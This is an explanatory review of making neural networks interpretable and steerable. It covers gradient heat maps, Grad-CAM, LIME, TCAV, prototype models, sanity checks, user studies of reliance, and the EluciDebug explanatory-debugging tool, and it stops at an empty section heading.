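# Making neural models interpretable and steerable by their users: visual explanation, interactive guidance, and users' knowledge and values

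## What users need to see and to change in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers it learned from examples, rather than from rules a person wrote, as in an ordinary program. Neural networks filter mail, read X-rays, recommend films and, in the form of large language models, answer questions and write code. Users often want to know why a network produced a particular output, and often want a different one next time. A doctor may notice that a model relies on the wrong sign of disease, while someone else may just want shorter answers. Research on interpretability, or explainable AI, tries to show people what a model's output depended on. Research on interactive machine learning and on steering gives people ways to change what the model does. The two overlap a lot because a person who wants to change a model usually has to find out what it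 is doing first.

### A classifier for hockey and baseball

Suppose a program sorts emails into two folders, hockey and baseball. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes such a program, built to study how people correct one. That program used a simpler statistical method, but the version here uses the arithmetic of neural networks, following the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

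Suppose the model has three inputs, each a number that describes one email: how often the word "stanley" occurs (hockey teams compete for the Stanley Cup), how often "inning" occurs, and a 1 if the sender is a colleague named Bob or a 0 otherwise. The model multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the products, and adds another number called the bias. It then passes the total z through the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and uses the result as the probability that the email is about hockey.

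Training sets the weights, which all start at zero. An email from Bob contains "stanley" twice and "inning" not at all, and a person has labelled it hockey. The total z is 0, so the model's output is 0.5. A loss function measures how far the output is from the label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, here −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. In this model, it equals the output minus the label (1 for hockey), times the input. The slopes are −1 for "stanley", 0 for "inning", −0.5 for Bob and −0.5 for the bias. Training then moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.1, 0 and 0.05, and the bias becomes 0.05. The output for the same email rises to 0.57, and its loss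 falls to 0.55. Training repeats this step over thousands of emails.

Bob's weight also went up, although nobody said that Bob was the reason for the label. It rose because his name appeared in an example labeled hockey. If he writes mostly about hockey, his weight will keep growing, and the model will have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it.

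When a model has only three weights, anyone can find the problem by reading them. A neural network proper has layers of hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each unit computes the same kind of sum, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result, called an activation, to the next layer. Activations change with every email, even though the weights are fixed once training ends.

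Hidden units make it hard to tell from a network's weights how each word affected a decision. For example, a hidden unit might add 1 if "ice" occurs and 1 if "score" occurs, subtract 1, and replace any negative result with zero. Its activation is then 1 when both words occur and 0 when only one does. The output layer might multiply that activation by 3. The weight on "ice" is always 1, but the word contributes nothing to the decision about one email and changes the decision about another, so nobody can work out its effect from that weight alone. The unit also has no label showing that it responds to the two words together. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, attribute the obscurity of deep networks to people not knowing what the hidden features stand for. They add that a complete trace of a network with millions of units would be too complex to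 follow, while any simplification loses some accuracy about what the network did. Large language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. Jurafsky and Martin describe their task as classification too, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class for the next word.

### Two directions of exchange

Explanation runs from the model to the user, and may be a sentence, a few similar examples, or a heat map that colours the influential words. Guidance runs the other way, with the user changing something and seeing the result.

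Guidance can fail when users can't see what the program is relying on. In an example from Kulesza and colleagues, an engineer named Alice wants Bob's emails to go to the sports folder if they mention hockey, to the project folder if they concern shared work, and otherwise to a folder with his name on it. She moves one of his hockey emails to the sports folder, hoping the program will learn to use the topic and ignore the sender. But her correction doesn't distinguish the two, because a corrected label, like the training step above, raises the weight of every input that was present. An explanation alone wouldn't help her either, since she might see "Bob" highlighted on the screen but have no way to change its influence.

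People also seem to want to give more feedback than a label can convey. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them respond however they liked. In many of the roughly 500 responses, people proposed new features, changed the importance of existing ones, or asked the program to extract different information from the text.

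A user can act on a model at seven points.

| Where the user acts | What the user does | In the email classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds, removes or relabels examples | Adds baseball emails from Bob |
| Reasons | Marks which evidence should count | Rules out the sender's name |
| Intermediate concepts | Corrects a named step on the way to the answer | Changes "mentions a trophy" from no to yes |
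| Activations | Alters the numbers inside the network as it runs | Turns down a component that responds to Bob |
| Instructions | Writes what the model should do | "Sort by topic, never by sender" |
| Preferences | Chooses between outputs, or between kinds of error | Picks the better of two sortings |
| Tests | Sets cases that the model has to pass | Collects fifty emails that it must sort correctly |

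Access to these points is uneven. Professionals outside computing can work on training data. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) reports a study, with 74 healthcare experts, of manual control, in which experts kept or removed data points and variables, and automated correction, in which algorithms found and repaired the problems. Anyone who can type can give a model instructions. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) observes that people interact with current AI almost entirely through prompts and outputs. Only three of the 11 interfaces to models' internals that it catalogues are for lay users. Activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, has become a common research technique, but *From Attribution to Action* (2026) finds that few researchers have evaluated such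 interventions with people.

### What users know, and what they want

A correction may rest on knowledge or on a value, and the two need different treatment.

The standard example of why users' knowledge matters is a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. Weld and Bansal recount that the model treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, which any doctor would find absurd. Caruana and colleagues concluded from the data that asthma patients probably did better because they received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model would have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated asthmatic, but it scored well on its test data, so accuracy alone would not have exposed the fault. The doctors caught it because the model was readable, with a separate curve for each factor. They could set the asthma term to zero, or add a variable for a recent visit to a lung specialist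 and retrain the model.

The other example is spam filtering. A filter can let junk through or discard real mail, and people differ on how much worse the second error is. Suppose a user thinks it is c times as bad. If the probability that a message is junk is p, discarding it has an expected loss of c(1 − p) and keeping it has an expected loss of p, so the filter should discard the message only when p exceeds c/(1 + c). The threshold is 0.5 for a user who minds both errors equally and 0.9 for one who thinks losing real mail is nine times worse. The filter should therefore discard a message with p = 0.7 for the first user but keep it for the second, and both decisions are correct given the users' preferences. ManiMatrix, a tool by Kapoor and colleagues that Amershi and colleagues describe, lets users click to raise or lower each type of error and then computes the matching decision boundary.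 Novices could do this quickly.

The doctor's claim about asthma can be checked with the right evidence, such as patients with and without asthma who received the same care, and it might turn out to be wrong. The nine is a fact about one person that nobody else can check, so the most anyone can record is whose number it is. When several people share a model, it is important to know which of their corrections are of this second kind, because more data will not settle a disagreement between them. Often one correction contains both kinds. For example, it is a fact that Bob's email is about hockey, but Alice decides whether it belongs under sports or under Bob.

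It also matters who corrects the model. End users apply a model to their own purposes and may know nothing about machine learning. Domain experts know the subject, as doctors know pneumonia. Model developers collect the data, train the network and can inspect its internals. For a long time, experts could work with models only through developers. Amershi and colleagues describe biochemists who met with machine-learning practitioners to criticise a grouping of proteins ("these two should not be together"), then waited while the practitioners adjusted the settings and computed a new grouping for the next meeting. One person can have more than one of these roles, but the roles call for different explanations. In Weld and Bansal's example, an applicant refused a mortgage because of a credit score and a data scientist looking for a bug have different questions. The roles also carry different authority,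 since a developer may understand a spam filter far better than its user but still has no standing to make the user's choices.

### From Crayons to intelligible AI

*Interactive Machine Learning*, a review by Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), traces the idea that a learner could question a person to 1980s work on query learning, in which an algorithm identifies an unknown concept by asking about it. The phrase "interactive machine learning" appears in the title of a University of Waikato technical report, *Interactive machine learning—letting users build classifiers* by Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000). It caught on in human-computer interaction with Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) and their program Crayons. Users painted strokes on a picture to mark foreground and background. The program then retrained its classifier and displayed the result, and users painted again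 wherever it was wrong.

Amershi and colleagues distinguish interactive machine learning from ordinary machine learning by its model updates, which are immediate, small and limited to one aspect of the model. These updates let people steer a model by trial and error. Users also changed as they trained models. Fiebrink and colleagues built the Wekinator, which lets musicians train a neural network to turn gestures into sounds. A professional cellist who was teaching it to recognise her bowing discovered that her articulation was less precise than she had believed. Other studies found that people are not always willing to answer a learner's questions. People teaching a robot that constantly asked questions found it annoying, and some reported that they had stopped thinking about what they were teaching.

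As deep networks spread, people wanted control over them as well as explanations suited to human users. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input will change the output, and can reliably alter that response. Their definition requires both explanation and guidance, and most explanation methods of the time did not attempt to provide both.

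### Mental models, trust and faithfulness

A mental model is a user's idea of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Someone who has seen the weight on Bob's name will expect his baseball news to land in the hockey folder, while someone who thinks the email program sorts by topic will be surprised. People form mental models whether or not anyone explains the system to them, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) counts knowledge of the system's limits as part of a good one. A mistaken model can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the case of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files for version-control software to skip) and so may send confidential data to an outside company. They also warn that findings are hard to compare because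 researchers elicit mental models by interviews, prediction tests, drawings and other methods, each with its own assumptions.

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good conduct from the other party, whereas reliance is an act. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish the two because people may accept an output to save time as well as because they trust it. Trust also depends on more than a system's quality. Wondimu and colleagues cite a finding that giving feedback to a system can lower a user's trust in it even when the feedback has made it more accurate.

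Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. A simple success rate doesn't measure either. If the email program sorts 95 messages in 100 correctly, a user who accepts everything will be right 95 times and over-rely five times. By the standard in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), that user is merely complying, since appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad and acting accordingly. Measuring reliance this way also requires a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that earlier research focused mostly on fields with clear standards, such as medicine and programming, and that over-reliance is much harder to detect when people defer to a language model on life choices or ethical judgments.

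Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A display that highlights "stanley" when the program had relied on Bob's name would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one.

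An explanation can help users perform better without being faithful to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with these highlights, although the highlights describe nothing that the model did. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will pass all of them. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

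## Visual explanation: how it is made and what people learn from it

People usually produce a visual explanation by applying a separate method to a trained model, and two methods can give quite different pictures of the same decision. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover the model and its logic as a whole. Users mostly see local ones, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray or coloured words in a review. Whether these displays help depends partly on what the colours mean, which is often less clear than it seems.

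### Gradient heat maps

The simplest attribution is the slope of a class's score (the total z) with respect to each input, whereas training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this attribution as E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the input and S is the score. In a picture the inputs are pixels, so the display colours each pixel according to its slope. The result is a gradient heat map, which researchers often call a saliency map.

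Suppose a classifier scores emails for hockey using only two inputs, with a weight of 0.5 on the count of "stanley" and a weight of 2 on Bob as the sender. An email from Bob that contains "stanley" six times scores 3 + 2 = 5. The gradient is (0.5, 2), which ranks Bob first. Many methods multiply the gradient by the input, which here gives (3, 2) and ranks "stanley" first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how fast the score would change if an input changed slightly, while the product measures how much each input contributed to this email's score. If the same email came from somebody else, Bob's gradient would still be 2 but his product would be 0. A user who sees only a highlighted name can't tell which quantity the colour represents. In an Oxford thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) warns that practitioners often want to know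 how much a model used a feature and read gradients as if they measured that.

Hidden units make things worse. Take the earlier unit that adds 3 to the total when "ice" and "score" both occur. At that point its slope is 3 for each word, so gradient times input credits the two words with 6, twice what the unit contributed. A method called integrated gradients repairs the sum. It starts from a baseline x̄ that stands for the absence of the features, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the slope on the way:

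(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The baseline here is an email containing neither word. Along the path from the baseline to the actual email, the unit stays at zero for the first half and then rises with a slope of 3 for each word. The average slope for each word is 1.5, so each word gets a credit of 1.5, and the two add up to 3. The result depends on the baseline, however. If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, a black pixel gets no credit, even if the model relied on its being black.

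Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces this by averaging the maps from many copies of the photograph, each with a little random noise added. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network, which gives much crisper maps that follow the outlines of objects.

### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture. Each layer produces a stack of grids, and each grid records where one pattern occurred. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2017) uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex and the grids are coarse, often seven cells by seven. It computes how steeply the class score changes with each cell's value, then averages these slopes within each grid to get that grid's weight. Finally, it adds up the weighted grids, sets negative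 totals to zero, and stretches the result over the picture.

Suppose one grid responds to beaks, with an activation of 1 in the top left cell and a weight of 0.8, and another responds to twigs, with an activation of 1 in the bottom right cell and a weight of −0.3. The map will show a warm patch of 0.8 at the top left and nothing at the bottom right, even though the twig lowered the score. The user sees a soft blob over the bird's head and can't tell from it whether the model used the shape of the beak, its colour, or the eye next to it.

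### Local surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, uses a surrogate to explain a single prediction and needs no access to the complicated model's internals. It makes many copies of the input with parts missing (words deleted, or patches of an image greyed out), runs the model on each, and fits a linear surrogate to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The user sees the words or patches with the largest coefficients.

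A linear surrogate can hide that a unit responds only to two words together, as with the "ice" and "score" unit. Of the four possible copies of the email, the unit gives 3 to the one with both words and 0 to the other three. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is −0.75 + 1.5 for "ice" + 1.5 for "score". It predicts 2.25 instead of 3 for the original email, and 0.75 instead of 0 for an email with only one of the words. The display would highlight both words equally. A user would then reasonably expect deleting "score" to halve the effect, but it removes the effect entirely.

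### Concept scores

Users sometimes want to ask about a property they can name, such as stripes, rather than about pixels or words. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a model is to such a property. The user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations at a chosen layer, learns to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction in which the probe's output for "striped" rises. For each picture of a zebra, the method computes the gradient g of the zebra score with respect to that layer's activations, and then the dot product g · v. With g = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive dot product, and the user typically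 sees the scores as a chart with one bar per concept.

Nicolson examined three ways these bars can mislead. A concept can get different scores at different layers, and nobody knows how to combine them into one answer for the whole model. Concept vectors can be entangled. For example, if red things in the data are often triangles, the vector for "red" partly stands for triangles too. Concept vectors can also depend on where the concept appeared in the picture. A more basic limit is that the user has to think of the concept first.

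### Examples and prototypes

A system can also explain a decision by showing similar cases. Some methods retrieve the training images closest to the new image, and others, called influence functions, rank training examples by how much each affected the model's loss on that image.

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for 200 species of bird that learns ten prototypes per species, each a small patch of a training photograph. For a new photograph, the model finds the region most similar to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and picks the species with the highest total. The user sees pairs of patches and can read them as "this looks like that". ProtoTree, a related model, arranges the prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether one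 is present.

Because the model computes its answer from these matches, the explanation is less likely to differ from the computation. But the model compares activations, and two patches with similar activations may not look alike to a person. When Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the matches, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own scores.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

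Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output downwards, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that reflects learning should change as the learned weights are replaced. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation, and its combination with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers were randomized.

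With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the positive and negative values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, which copies the picture onto the map. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the random network's map for a real explanation, especially if the display ignored the signs.

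In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training data, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The team also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model, and its output closely resembled some of the published heat maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that methods that failed these checks had done well on other metrics.

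*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes these checks depends on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. So a method that failed the checks in 2018 may work well on some tasks, but a user looking at a single map can't easily tell whether their task is one of them.

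### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Finding shortcuts is probably the most common reason people give for wanting heat maps. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether such explanations help users find a shortcut they don't already suspect.

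They planted shortcuts in three sets of images: X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. They kept a faulty model only if adding the shortcut to a picture from another class switched the model's answer to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and a sound model only if this happened less than 10% of the time. Then they compared the maps using a measure of visual similarity on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical images score 1.

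When a picture contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted it. In the dog photographs, the faulty model's maps from four gradient methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But the sound model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on the same comparison, so a person who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, where the faulty model scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the sound one 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. TCAV gave fewer false alarms and could confirm a tag or stripes if the user thought to test for them, but it also missed the blur.

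The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts but not others. Without any explanation, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 in both groups. It fell to 3 among uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and to 2 only among warned participants who saw TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not work for unknown shortcuts. That seems right if the aim is to keep a faulty model out of use, but SmoothGrad and TCAV had some effect, since uninformed participants who saw either one rated the sound model one point higher than the faulty one.

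*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the failure is. It proposes a way to measure how much explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may be able to reveal a shortcut nobody has identified. But a measurable difference between two sets of maps does not show that a person would notice the fault in one of them.

### Predicting what a model will do

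*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews experiments with saliency maps and separates tasks about the image, such as finding a tumour, from tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer. Tasks about the AI test a user's mental model of it fairly directly.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for such a test and analysed results from about 240 for each of three problems. Participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and, in most groups, a heat map. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without any map, and repeated this twice with further examples. One group never saw a map, and another saw a fake one, computed from the picture without using the model, to control for the possibility that any colourful overlay might make people pay more attention.

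For a wolf and husky classifier that relied on the background, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its answers in the last round, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. The fake maps didn't help. In telling apart two families of leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients raised accuracy by 11 to 13% on average. Plain gradients were among the worst methods for the wolves and among the best for the leaves, so no method was best overall. On the third problem, predicting when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, people did no better with any of the methods than with no explanation.

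The usual faithfulness scores did not predict any of this. Colin and colleagues used a deletion test on pixels rather than words, and the maps that scored best were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Their explanation for the fox results is that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. Highlighting an ear is informative when the model might have been using the snow instead, but much less so when both animals have ears and the model is responding to some detail of their shape. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers three problems, but the explanation fits what Grad-CAM computes.

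### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Users mostly want to know whether to believe a prediction. Kim and colleagues built HIVE, a set of standard experiments on this question, and ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Most of the studies used photographs of birds with the species names removed, so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, they saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results for birds. The BagNet model adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heat maps are part of how it reaches a prediction.

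| Display | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the right one of four, model correct | Picked the right one of four, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

With every display, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Grad-CAM was the most helpful for choosing among four candidates when the model was right, but it was close to useless when the model was wrong, which is when users need the help. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before switching to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

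The prototype results are open to some doubt. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hides numbers that the models use. Colin and colleagues complain that HIVE simplified some displays, which makes comparison unfair. ProtoTree had 511 decision points, and participants in the HIVE study made only the last two decisions. But pilot testers had found the full tree overwhelming, so the original display probably would not have done better.

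### Decisions made with advice

By 2020 several experiments had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI alone had done better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Under those conditions, even a bad explanation will raise people's accuracy if it makes them agree with the AI more often.

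Their own study had 1,626 participants and used an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, chosen by LIME or by a person. For the test questions, it was a short written argument. Participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but not by simply copying the AI.

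On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People reached 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME highlights were added. Explanations also made no significant difference on the other two tasks, law questions and book reviews. On beer reviews and law questions, people showed over-reliance in the strict sense: explaining the AI's answer made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, highlights instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes there.

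Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases but did not get significantly more answers right. Rejecting bad advice helps only if the person can also solve the problem. Explanations written by people did no better on accuracy, so LIME's weakness cannot fully explain the lack of improvement.

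Clinicians differ more from one another than these averages suggest. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Participants worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and a ProtoPNet-style display of similar training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanations. The second drop was not statistically significant, and practice could also account for it because everyone went through the stages in the same order.

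Between the second and third stages, six participants improved and four got worse, with changes ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a loss of 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. One participant reported that the display "helped me see the area of the image the model was looking at". Another couldn't understand why some explanations came from completely different stages of pregnancy.

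The explanations did not increase trust as intended. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Nicolson's thesis describes this as a loss of trust, but with ten participants neither change was statistically significant, and the journal article reports no effect. Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance. Participants ignored the model's estimate when it was better than their own about twice as often as they followed it when it was worse. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to accept its estimates. The task was also unfamiliar to them, since sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

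Reviews that pool many such studies suggest a small benefit. Haag described the experiments as inconsistent in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024). A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people given advice with explanations perform better than people given no support, but only a little better than people given advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be somewhat overestimated. The results for trust are slightly more positive. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher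 trust, though higher trust is only beneficial if the advice deserves it.

### Who benefits from explanations

Some users gain more from explanations than the average user does. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, concludes that explanations can improve performance, particularly for novices, although over-reliance and under-reliance remain risks. Nicolson and colleagues cite a similar finding for X-rays, where explanations helped non-experts but did not significantly help people who were already expert at the task. Novices can presumably learn more from a highlighted region, but they are also less likely to notice when it is the wrong one.

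The kind of error also matters. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of systems that judge how far a cancer has spread, one display let radiologists check individual lesions but gave them little help with the logic linking the lesions to the stage. Radiologists most trusted the display closest to their own clinical reasoning, but it also took more effort to use.

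The best evidence for these methods comes from developers looking for faults. Nicolson trained a chest X-ray classifier on data from which he had removed every patient with a collapsed lung and no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so the model could learn to detect the device instead of the collapsed lung. On test data with the same gap, its area under the curve for collapsed lungs (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.81, against 0.73 for a normally trained model on the full test data. Ordinary testing would therefore have made the faulty model look better. He then used a variant of TCAV that builds concept vectors from text to rank sentences from radiology reports by how strongly each raised the score for a collapsed lung. Support devices appeared in 44 of the top 50 sentences, compared with 13 of 50 for the normal model, so a developer who read the list would probably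 have noticed the problem.

Nicolson also entered the method in a competition whose organisers had planted hidden triggers in an image classifier, so that, for example, a picture containing a fork could be classified as "cicada". For twelve triggers, online workers saw the five highest-ranked concepts and chose the trigger from eight options. They were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. For four secret triggers, the entrants knew which classes were affected and could keep testing new words as they formed suspicions. They found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. These were everyday objects, the kind of trigger the method handled best, and Nicolson doubts that he would have found them if they had been changes of visual style.

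## Correcting a model's reasons

A developer who finds that an X-ray classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the presence of a pacemaker, can try to remove it by collecting more varied images or changing some labels, but neither step identifies the part of the image that caused the problem. Alternatively, people can correct the explanation by striking out the word or region that should not have counted, and the program then changes the model to fit. Researchers first tried this on simple text classifiers, where editing the explanation also edits the model. In neural networks, a correction may improve the explanation without much changing the model's behaviour.

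### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza and colleagues call their approach explanatory debugging. The program explains each prediction, and the user corrects the program by editing the explanation. They built it on two principles, explainability and correctability.

An explanation must be sound, meaning that everything in it is true of the model, and complete, meaning that it includes everything the model uses. It must also not overwhelm people, which conflicts with the other two requirements. Describing a neural network as a decision tree makes the explanation easier to follow but less sound, and listing only the top ten of 10,000 features makes it less complete. Kulesza and colleagues simplified the model instead. Their program, EluciDebug, started with only ten words because a classifier with 50 did no better in their tests.

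Correctability means that users can act on the explanation, undo any change, and see the effect of each change, however small. The program must also honour all feedback. This requirement draws on a study of learning thermostats, in which people became less willing to give feedback when the device seemed to disregard it.

EluciDebug, the source of the earlier hockey and baseball example, looks like an email program. Beside each message, it shows the words that influenced the prediction, with larger type for those that favoured one folder more strongly, and a chart of the two folders' sizes. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder for each word. Users can add words, remove them, or drag the bars up and down. Arrows then mark every number that changed, and a grey background marks every message whose predicted folder changed.

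The program can respond at once because it uses naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message d and a folder c, it computes

Pr(c | d) ∝ Pr(c) × ∏ₙ Pr(wₙ | c)^fₙ

Here Pr(c) is the share of labelled messages that are in folder c, and fₙ is how often word wₙ occurs in the new message. The probability of a word within a folder is

Pr(wₙ | c) = (pₙ + Fₙ) / (Σp + ΣF)

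where Fₙ counts the word's occurrences in that folder's labelled messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The term pₙ is a number of imaginary occurrences, normally 1, which keeps an unseen word from getting a probability of zero. When a user drags a bar, pₙ changes.

Suppose the folders are equally large, the classifier uses ten words, and those words occur a total of 30 times in each folder. The denominator is 10 + 30 = 40 for both. A new message contains "stanley" and "season" once each. "Stanley" has occurred once in hockey messages and never in baseball ones, while "season" has occurred once in hockey and five times in baseball. Hockey scores 0.5 × 2/40 × 2/40 = 0.00125 and baseball scores 0.5 × 1/40 × 6/40 = 0.001875, so the program puts the message in the baseball folder with 60% confidence. The user knows that the Stanley Cup is a hockey trophy and drags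 the hockey bar for "stanley" upwards, which raises its pₙ from 1 to 5. Hockey's denominator becomes 44 and its score becomes 0.5 × 6/44 × 2/44, or about 0.0031, so the program moves the message to the hockey folder with 62% confidence.

Adding four imaginary occurrences to 30 real ones has a large effect, but the same four would have hardly any effect once there were 3,000 real ones. EluciDebug therefore recalculates pₙ after each new label to keep the user's edit in proportion as labelled messages accumulate.

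### The EluciDebug experiment

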